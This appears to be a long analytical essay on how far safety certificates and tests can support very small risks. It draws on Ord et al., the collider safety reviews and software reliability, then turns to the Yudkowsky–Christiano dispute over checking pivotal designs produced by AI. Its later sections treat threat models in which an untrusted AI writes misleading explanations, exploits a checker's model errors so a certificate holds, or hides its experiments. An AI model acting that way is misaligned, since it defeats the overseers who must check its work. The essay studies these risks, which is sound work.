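Size also affects strength. A bridge copied at one-tenth scale in the same steel has a thousandth of the weight, and its members have a hundredth of the cross-section, so its own weight strains the steel only a tenth as much. Engineers know about this effect and can correct for it by hanging extra weights on the model. If they don't know about an effect, they can't know which quantity the model has to match.

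Scale models are of little use for molecules and living things. Nobody can make a smaller version of a drug. Researchers try drugs on mice first, but no similarity rule lets them calculate a person's response from a mouse's. They can, however, try a low dose on a few volunteers, so scale models matter less for drugs than for bridges.

### Small or reversible releases

People can also use the real design on a small scale and expand only if nothing goes wrong. This tests the actual object in its real surroundings. It works best when harm grows steadily with scale and appears quickly. The Millennium Bridge began to sway only above a critical number of walkers, so a trial with fewer people would have missed the problem. A small trial can also end before a slow effect appears, such as a material becoming brittle after ten years.

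A way to reverse the release reduces the harm from design errors, but it has to work under the same conditions as the design. For example, a microbe might carry a gene that kills it when a nutrient runs out. A test in a sealed tank can show that the gene works there, but not that a river lacks the nutrient. A mutation that disables the gene is also more likely to arise in a large population, so a safeguard that worked in every small trial could fail after a wide release.

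A trial of anything that reproduces is hard to keep small. A thousand microbes that double in number every day become about a billion in 20 days. If the first sign of harm takes a month to appear, a small trial will have become a full release before anyone has a reason to stop it.

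## How small a risk a certificate can support

People who release a microbe they cannot recall will want the chance of disaster to be extremely small. A certificate can state, for example, that the microbe's safeguards fail in at most one release in a billion. But that figure comes from a calculation within a physical model, so it doesn't include the chance that the model is wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include it. They call an argument sound if its theory and model are accurate enough for the purpose and its calculations are correct. For a design, the overall risk is

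P(failure) = P(failure | sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | unsound) × P(unsound)

where P(failure | sound) means the chance of failure if the argument is sound. A certificate supplies only that number. Suppose it is 1 in a billion, the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and a design certified with a wrong model has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. Then

P(failure) ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001

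or 1 in 10,000. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a wrong model, so the certified figure hardly matters. The table repeats the calculation for other certified risks.

| Certified risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Zero | 1 in 10,000 |

Even a proof that the design cannot fail leaves a risk of 1 in 10,000. The correction is negligible when the reported risk is 1 in 100, so the formula matters mainly for designs that must almost never fail. Ord and colleagues use a milder example, in which a flawed argument leads to catastrophe only 1 time in 1,000. A reported risk of 1 in a billion then becomes about 1 in a million.

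### How often arguments are wrong

Ord and colleagues roughly estimated P(unsound) from how often journals retract papers. A 2007 study of a large database of biomedical articles found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. It estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit, since many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction.

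Retraction rates are indirect evidence about physical models. Some retractions are for misconduct, biomedical papers may contain more errors than physics papers, and a paper can contain a mistake and still reach the right conclusion. A figure of 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable starting point when there is no better evidence, such as the model's own record of predictions.

Ord and colleagues also divide the ways an argument can go wrong into three:

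P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. His theory was inadequate because it left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet. NASA lost a Mars orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

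A certificate protects mainly against calculation errors. If the theory, the model and the calculations each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the argument has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of being unsound. Checking the calculations perfectly reduces that to about 2 in 1,000.

### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues' main example of a wrong model is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. They write that its designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, while Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7. The actual yield was 15 megatons. The designers understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

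Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. A certificate that the explosion would stay below 10 megatons could have had no logical mistakes, because the claim was true in the designers' model.

The designers were experts in a mature science and knew what was at stake, so expertise and care are not enough to rule out a serious omission. But we can't estimate how often such predictions fail from one memorable failure.

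### The collider safety reports

In 1999, physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory were preparing to collide gold nuclei in the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that the collisions would make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Brookhaven's reviewers argued in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that theory alone could confidently exclude this. They also pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

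Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed that the Moon's survival might not show that colliders are safe. A strangelet made on the Moon would be moving at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up, whereas a collider might make one almost at rest. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would collect in newly forming stars and destroy them, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. From this they derived an upper limit of about 2 in a billion on the risk from each year of running RHIC.

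Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being unsound, more than a million times the stated limit.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that the Brookhaven reviewers' limits for ten years of running ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, depending on what they assumed about strangelets. Neither group stated how confident people should be in the assumptions. The Brookhaven reviewers at first called even their weaker limits comfortable. They withdrew that description after Kent's criticism, but still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient.

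The Earth's survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if a disaster had destroyed it. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, they allowed for it by using the Earth's fairly late formation, reasoning that if disasters were common, most civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours. They put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion a year. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that a planet formed late is as likely to survive the next billion years as one formed early, so its age is not evidence of how common disasters are. If he is right, the correction that Ord and colleagues cite was unsound. Dar and colleagues' evidence from exploding stars is less affected by the original problem, because people can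 survive to see distant stars explode.

For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, the main worry was microscopic black holes. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a safety report from 2003 had relied on the theory that such black holes evaporate. Nobody has observed such evaporation directly. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) gave further arguments that would hold even if the theory were wrong.

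If black holes were stable, most would carry an electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, both of which have survived. If they were stable but neutral, they would either grow too slowly to harm the Earth for billions of years or already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ellis and colleagues concluded that the black holes presented "no conceivable danger", but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Justifying that figure as the overall risk would require showing that the chance of the argument being unsound and a disaster happening is also below 10⁻⁴⁰.

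Ord and colleagues praised the layered arguments but did not think they settled the matter. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths (the probability of disaster multiplied by the number of people) would allow a risk of about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster if it were unsound would have to be below 0.15%. They offered these numbers only as an illustration, but found no plausible numbers that met the limit without further argument.

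The evidence from stars arguably supplies part of that argument, because it counts against dangers nobody has a theory for. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but that would have been likely even if the risk had been 1 in 1,000.

A safety argument for one machine may not cover the next. Sokolov and Pshirkov had to redo the analysis of black holes when physicists proposed a collider with about seven times the LHC's energy (*Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, 2016).

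### Objections to the formula

Nobody can directly measure the chance that a model is wrong, and an invented number can look more scientific than it is. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and found convincing reasons why it could not. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found no calculation that could have produced such a figure, and the physicist Hans Bethe, whom he asked through an intermediary, thought Compton had made it up.

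Ord and colleagues agree that accurate values are usually out of reach, but rough ones can be enough. The certified 1 in a billion is the larger part of the risk only if P(failure | unsound) × P(unsound) is below 1 in a billion, as it would be if both probabilities were 1 in 32,000. Anyone who takes the certified figure at face value is therefore assuming that this product is tiny, even if they haven't tried to estimate it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that people managing risks often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

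Another objection is that a wrong model seldom leads to catastrophe. An error can be on the safe side, like the one that made Curiosity land more gently than planned. If a wrong model led to failure only one time in a million, the overall risk in the first example would be 2 in a billion, and the certificate would be nearly as good as it seemed.

This objection is strong for designs with no plausible way of doing great harm. Ord and colleagues similarly argue that dropping a pencil seems no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it. The objection is weaker for a microbe that can reproduce in the wild and for a design that a search may have picked because of the model's errors.

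The formula applies to Ord and colleagues' own argument too. They suppose that there is a 90% chance they are mistaken and people should take reported risks at face value. For a reported risk of 1 in a billion that they would raise to 1 in a million, this gives

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still about a hundred times the reported figure.

### What a second argument adds

People can reduce the risk from an unsound argument by finding another that reaches the same conclusion in a different way. This helps less if both can be wrong for the same reason, as local checks can be when they use the same physical model. Suppose each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and the design has a 1 in 10 chance of failing if both are. The risk of failure from unsound arguments is then 1 in 10 million if the arguments are independent, but 1 in 10,000 if they are always unsound together.

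| Arguments for the design's safety | Chance that all are unsound | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two, independent | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| Two, sharing an assumption with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Two, sharing an assumption with a 1 in 2,000 chance of being false | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 20,000 |

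A second, independent argument cuts the risk by a factor of a thousand, but one that shares half of the first argument's possible errors only halves it. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives a more extreme example, in which three versions of a program vote once a second and each version fails once in a million runs. The chance of a wrong vote within an hour is about 1 in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as 1 in 100 if they don't.

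Sometimes a second argument is most likely to hold when the first fails. If black holes do not evaporate, some basic physics must be wrong. According to Ellis and colleagues, a black hole would need very similar physics to lose its electric charge. The black holes would therefore probably stay charged, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun would be good evidence that such black holes are harmless. So people comparing two arguments should ask how likely the second is to hold if the first is wrong.

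Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team argue that the risk is low while another looks for ways the disaster could happen, and having each criticise the other's work. They think such methods could often make errors many times less likely.

### What tests can show by themselves

Tests of the real object avoid the problem of a wrong model, but they need enormous numbers of trials to support very small risks. If each of n independent trials has a chance p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, people can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about

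3 / n

Thirty trials support a risk limit of about 1 in 10, and 3,000 trials support 1 in 1,000. A limit of 1 in a billion would take three billion trials.

Butler and Finelli considered software for uses such as aircraft control, which may be required to have no more than a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the process enough. For one program, Butler and Finelli estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

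Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. If people start with no opinion about a system and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Combining tests with other evidence, such as the record of the method that produced the system, helps only modestly. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and people knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that its next product succeeds is

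(n + 1) / (n + 2)

An AI system whose first ten designs all worked would get 92%, provided the next design is similar to those ten.

Trials also have to be independent. A tube can hold trillions of copies of a DNA strand, but they all share the same solution and temperature. If they stay paired, that is closer to one successful trial than to trillions, because it gives no information about what would happen in a crowded cell.

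Natural events can sometimes serve as trials. Ellis and colleagues estimated that cosmic rays have repeated the LHC's entire programme of collisions about 100,000 times on the Earth and a billion times on the Sun. If these collisions were equivalent to the LHC's, the 3/n rule would limit the risk to 3 in 100,000 based on the Earth's survival and 3 in a billion based on the Sun's. But cosmic rays produce faster particles than a collider does, so physicists need a further argument that the trials count, which could be unsound. A newly designed molecule may have no natural counterpart.

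For designs that can be made in quantity, the rule can give a value for P(unsound). Suppose chemists test 3,000 strands under the conditions of use and the nearest-neighbour model is never wrong by more than the 3 °C that a certificate allows. They can then be 95% confident that the error exceeds 3 °C for fewer than 1 in 1,000 such strands. If a larger error led to failure one time in ten, they could claim only that the overall risk was at most about 1 in 10,000, even if the certificate stated 1 in a billion. The tested strands would have to come from the same kind of search as the strand intended for use. For a one-shot design unlike anything already tested, n is zero and the rule gives no limit.

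## The dispute over world-altering designs from AI systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is about designs of this kind, which nobody can test before using them on the world. He claims that advanced AI will produce no pivotal output that people can check and then safely act on. He would accept a system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. His argument therefore doesn't depend on the old complaint that proofs about physical things are never certain.

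His reasoning is spread over several numbered points. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People cannot end the dangerous period with what they now know. If they could, they would not need an AI system to do it.
2. A plan that would end it must therefore use things the AI system has worked out about the world and people have not.
3. The plan takes effect through the real world, which is vast and which people only partly know.
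4. People therefore cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do.
5. They cannot rely on the system's explanation either, because a capable system with bad aims could write a misleading one.

He concludes that any plan people can fully check is too weak to be pivotal.

Step 3 is the model-reality gap, which certificates don't help with. They do help with the human limits in step 5 and in the part of step 4 about how much reasoning people can follow, because neither fatigue nor persuasion affects a checker, even over a million lines of proof.

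Step 2 combines two cases. In the first, people know the relevant laws but haven't worked out what follows from them because that takes a very long search. A proof can deal with this case. In the second, people don't know the relevant law. Yudkowsky's example is an air conditioner shown to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study the whole design and still not see why the air comes out cold. A perfect checker using thirteenth-century physics could not certify the machine, because its model would lack the relevant law.

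The AI system could teach people the missing law, and they could test it, just as anyone can compress a gas and feel it warm up. But confirming the law that makes a machine work does not reveal everything else the machine will do. Engineers who understood refrigeration well used CFCs for about forty years before chemists realised, in 1974, that the gases could damage the ozone layer.

Step 4 is also stricter than safety requires. People don't need to know everything a plan will do if they can show that it stays within certain bounds, as they can for a weight on a spring. This works for a plan with few ways of affecting anything, but for a plan that changes the whole world, the model would have to include every route by which the plan might do harm.

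### A reader's example

One reader agreed with nearly all of the essay but objected that checking a mathematical proof can be much easier than finding it, so people might check the work of a system cleverer than themselves. Yudkowsky answered that if an act that people could check this way existed, its supporters should name it.

A reader then proposed what they called a "strong-but-checkable" pivotal act. The AI system would produce only a program that simulates atoms quickly and accurately. Human engineers would use the program to design molecular machines themselves, wearing virtual-reality headsets to see the atoms move. Their main product would be a scanner that reads a frozen human brain layer by layer in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. Fast-running copies of talented researchers would then work out how to make AI systems safe before anyone else built a dangerous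 one.

The reader proposed several checks on the program:

- compare it with a slower simulation that people already trust, on pieces of matter small enough for both;
- require a proof that it conserves energy, momentum and electric charge;
- have other software search for cases where the two simulations disagree;
- require error bounds with machine-checkable proofs;
- make it take the same time on every input, so that it can't steer engineers by running slowly on some designs.

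Yudkowsky replied that he had needed to think for longer than five seconds, which was "already a huge victory". He restated the idea as asking for design tools instead of designs, and thought its appeal was that the AI would find it harder to use abilities meant for something helpful to build something harmful. He did not say whether it would work. The reader agreed with his summary and said the big unproven assumption was that an AI could be strong enough to write the program but too weak to manipulate people. Another participant thought the general strategy was promising, and gave AlphaFold2 as a primitive example of a tool that is useful and safe but not nearly useful enough.

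The proposal deals better with a dishonest designer than with a wrong model. Most of the checks compare one calculation with another. A simulation in which ice melts at 112 °C can conserve energy and agree with a slower simulation that makes the same mistake. The reader also conceded that small errors can multiply as a simulation grows, so agreement on small pieces does not guarantee agreement on a whole machine. The engineers would also need to compare the program with measurements, including new measurements for any structure unlike those in existing data. Even then, as they searched for designs that performed well in the simulation, they would tend to pick designs whose performance it overestimated.

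### Is checking really easier?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a more general answer in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He called Yudkowsky's claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", arguing that checking is much easier than producing in practical research and development in virtually every field. He also expects early powerful AI systems to carry out large projects by learning smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combining these abilities in big collaborations. People would therefore seldom have to accept or reject one enormous plan as a whole.

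Experts who work on the problem are divided. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) reports how eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, rated each of Yudkowsky's points. His claim about checking was among the most controversial. One member who disagreed with it gave Christiano's reason, and another rejected the idea of a pivotal act.

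*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* suggests that disagreement over how easy checking is may account for most of the difference between its author's views and Christiano's. In related discussions, critics of Christiano's position have argued that checking is not easy, even within physics, when nobody has a robust mathematical description of the thing being checked. They add that producing something can be easier than checking it, because a producer can use only methods they understand, while a checker has to deal with whatever they are given. For example, a programmer who writes simple code knows what is in it, but a customer who receives a large program from a contractor has to look for security holes throughout.

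Christiano is right about most research, but in most research people check their work partly by trying it out. A chemist can test a new catalyst in an afternoon. Without that test, she would have to predict from the formula alone how the catalyst will behave, which may be no easier than designing it. Experience of checking in ordinary laboratories is therefore weak evidence about one-shot designs. Christiano accepts that some first attempt at a dangerous level will have to succeed, but unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks people can learn a lot from experiments before then.

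### Drexler's margins

Yudkowsky's usual example of a powerful design is molecular nanotechnology, machines whose parts are single molecules with every atom in a chosen place. He has said that people basically know such machines are possible, and that machines with strong covalent bonds could be to bacteria as aeroplanes are to birds. He bases this on physics, existing biology and the work of the engineer Eric Drexler.

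Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) analyses gears, bearings, pumps, computers and whole factories on this scale. Nobody could build them, so he could not test them. He looked for designs that should work despite what people don't know, rather than trying to predict the best machines anyone will ever make. His later book *Radical Abundance*, which a commenter quotes at length under the post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, explains the approach. He writes that engineers avoid the unknown, which scientists seek out. Where engineers can't avoid it, they add a margin of safety or put the device in a box that keeps the unpredictable world out. A pipe, for example, still delivers water to the tap even though nobody can calculate the turbulent swirls inside it.

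A molecular arm that places reactive molecules is a good example. Heat makes the arm tremble, and its tip strays from the intended position by a typical distance of

σ = √(k_B T / k)

where T is the temperature and k the arm's stiffness. Suppose a reaction goes wrong if the tip is more than 0.1 nanometres off to either side, which is about the precision that Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that has investigated the technology, lists in its account of Drexler's proposal. At room temperature the formula gives these rates.

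| Predicted stiffness of the arm | Misplaced molecules if the prediction is right | If the real arm is half as stiff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 newtons per metre | 1 in a million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 40 newtons per metre | almost none | 1 in 270 billion |

At a million operations a second, the first arm would make one error a second even if the prediction were perfect, and 500 a second if the arm were half as stiff as predicted. The second arm is stiffer and would make only one error every three days if it too were half as stiff as predicted, so choosing it makes a large mistake in the model nearly harmless.

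This is the transfer result again, with a margin larger than the error. It is sound for errors in a quantity the designer has considered, but extra stiffness does not protect against a chemical reaction the designer overlooked.

Drexler has another way of coping with ignorance, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes. Suppose a machine needs five subsystems (a motor, a power supply, a vacuum pump, a pressure sensor and a gas-tight wall) and engineers can think of ten plausible ways to make each. If every option has, say, an independent 50% chance of working, then the chance that at least one option works for all five subsystems is

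(1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵ ≈ 99.5%

Drexler's argument is a strong one that some version of the machine is possible. But if each option has a 50% chance of working, someone who has to choose one for each of five subsystems without testing any has only a 0.5⁵, or about 3%, chance of getting all five right. A certificate is about one particular design, so Drexler's argument can't replace one. People who cite *Nanosystems* as evidence that an AI system could get such a machine right the first time are drawing a conclusion its method doesn't support.

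### Smalley's objections

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought Drexler's machines were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents the letters the two exchanged. Smalley had argued that a device for placing atoms would need many fingers, which would be too fat to fit and would stick to the atoms. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would hold whole molecules in position, as enzymes do, and let them react.

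Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, and that nothing in water can make silicon or steel. Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that positioning the molecules would prevent most unwanted reactions. He added that if a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or choose something else to make. Smalley ended by saying he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that would work reliably was anything but "a very, very short list". The Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reprints a letter from the following June, in which Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis requires water.

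Drexler's arguments about fingers and water were stronger. The length of the list matters more for certificates, but it can't be settled from the letters, because people would have to try the reactions to find out. Drexler didn't expect anyone to build a molecular factory in one step. He called for a "multistage" effort that would start with machines assembled in solution and use each generation of machines to build a more precise one.

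### Whether nanobots could work first time

The nanobot post assumes for the sake of argument that self-replicating molecular machines are possible. It argues that even a superintelligent AI couldn't get them right without experiments, because nobody has data on how such machines behave and intelligence can't replace that data. The AI system would need good laboratories, prototypes and detailed reports of how each prototype failed.

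The author answers four objections. Engineers often design a circuit board that works first time, but they use chips whose behaviour is well known, and the behaviour of nanomachines has not been catalogued in this way. An AI system could simulate the machines from known laws, but the exact calculations are too large, and the usual shortcuts need experiments to justify them. It could start from living cells, which already copy themselves, but it would still have to turn them into a network that can run complex software. It could hide its experiments inside innocent-looking research, but unrelated experiments would not produce the measurements it needed.

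A commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that the same reasoning would have led people in 2008 to conclude that no superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold2, which is nothing like a superintelligence, later predicted the structures of most natural proteins. The commenter added that a designer has an easier task than a predictor, because the designer can choose the few proteins that fold in especially predictable ways. Others pointed out that a plan can include backup options and its own experiments.

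The reply is a fair warning against calling things impossible. Its strongest point, which Drexler and Omohundro also make, is about choosing predictable cases. But AlphaFold2 learned from a large database of protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Its success shows how much a program can learn from plentiful data, and is weaker evidence about machines for which no such data exist.

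Designed proteins give a rough idea of how often AI designs worked in 2025. BindCraft's binders, which are proteins designed to attach to a chosen target, worked about 46% of the time on average without further rounds of improvement. Sceptics in 2008 would hardly have expected that rate. If a device needed five such proteins, and each had an independent 46% chance of working, all five would work about 2% of the time. With ten candidates for each protein, a working set would almost certainly exist, but somebody would have to test the candidates to find it. A much better designer would need fewer tests, but nobody has shown that it would need none.

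If the post is right, a hostile AI system could not quickly replace the people it depends on, and people would have time to notice its experiments. Anyone planning a pivotal act with nanomachines would face the same delay. They might also carry out whatever physical work the AI system requested, which, according to the post, would make an imperfectly aligned system much more dangerous.

### Three ways to proceed

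People with a certified, world-altering design from an AI system they don't trust could insist that the design stay within the range where the certificate's model has been validated, test the design in stages, or accept the risk that the model is wrong.

New designs don't always need new facts, so an AI system might produce a pivotal design while staying within the validated range. A modern processor has billions of parts, each of a kind that engineers had measured thoroughly, yet nobody could have found the arrangement by hand. An AI system might likewise combine well-tested parts into something that people could never have designed. This is a gap in Yudkowsky's argument, whose first two steps suggest that staying within the validated range would rule out anything pivotal. People may be unable to find a design because there are too many possibilities to search, rather than because they don't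 know some law of nature.

The surroundings are a greater difficulty. Yudkowsky says that machines built to destroy the world's GPUs would have to operate in an incredibly complicated open environment, and nobody has validated a model of all the places where GPUs are. A device that stays inside a sealed laboratory is far easier to keep within the range its model was validated for. The brain scanner is such a device, but its value depends on whether the copied brains think properly, and no validated model covers that. In both cases, the part of the plan that would make it pivotal lies outside the validated range.

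Testing in stages lets people extend the tested range as they go, and Drexler expected molecular manufacturing to develop this way. But it takes time, and Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. *Nanosystems* divides its path to molecular manufacturing into four main stages, which would use up those two years even if each took only six months. Yudkowsky also notes that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, since people would notice. Staged testing can therefore produce something pivotal only if the developer has a long lead or the others agree to wait, and even then the last stage would be the first use at full scale.

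Accepting the risk leaves the design as powerful as before, and whether it is reasonable depends on the risk of waiting. If using the design carries a 30% chance of catastrophe, someone who thinks waiting carries a 95% chance should use it, while someone who puts that chance at 10% should not, even though both have the same certificate. Yudkowsky is willing to tolerate large risks because he is pessimistic about waiting, a view that Christiano and most of the DeepMind respondents do not fully share.

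The 30% would also be hard to estimate. If the designer were honest, people could base the estimate on how often the model had been wrong about similar designs. But a designer that intends harm, and knows the model's errors better than the checker does, could choose a design whose certificate is valid because of those errors, so the model's past record would be weak evidence about that design. Anyone who goes ahead on these terms has given up on checking the design safely, which is what Yudkowsky said they would have to do.

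### Many steps by many people

All three options assume that one group must decide about one design. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no single act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be pivotal, and takes this as a reason to stop looking for one. His example of a shared process is an "AI immune system", in which the internet and the devices on it would become much more secure, and a network of emitters could disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI system. Different states and companies would design, build and install the parts in their own territory.

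Critch argues that this is safer because the world changes piece by piece. He also thinks it is more feasible, because a laboratory that plans to destroy its rivals' computers frightens them into racing to act first and has to hire people willing to do that. He does not predict that the necessary cooperation will happen.

Yudkowsky answered that the example sounds mild only because it is vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter doubted that the monitoring could be secure, because software that can recognise a rogue AI system would have to be complicated, and complicated software is usually open to attack. These are good objections to the example, but they apply at least as much to one laboratory acting alone.

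Others have also moved away from the single act. Several of the DeepMind respondents thought that human cooperation, perhaps with help from narrow AI systems, could end the dangerous period. Christiano expects risk to fall through many contributions, such as better safety research and convincing demonstrations of danger. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* instead uses the term "AI defense system", which leaves open what form the protection takes.

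A shared process makes staged testing easier. Each step can stay close to what people have already tried, and different groups can check one another's measurements. This approach works less well where harm begins suddenly at some threshold, as the sway of the Millennium Bridge did, or where every group uses the same faulty model. It also fails if one developer refuses to wait.

Writers on AI safety were still citing Critch's distinction in 2025, for example in a January reply to critics of guaranteed safe AI. Practical work has meanwhile moved towards the part of his example that is easiest to do gradually. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began with an emphasis on physical systems, now concentrates on proving that software and hardware are secure. If a proof about software rests on a false assumption, engineers can usually issue a correction the same week. The emitters would be harder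 to introduce gradually, because a false alarm would destroy somebody's equipment before anyone could correct the model that caused it.
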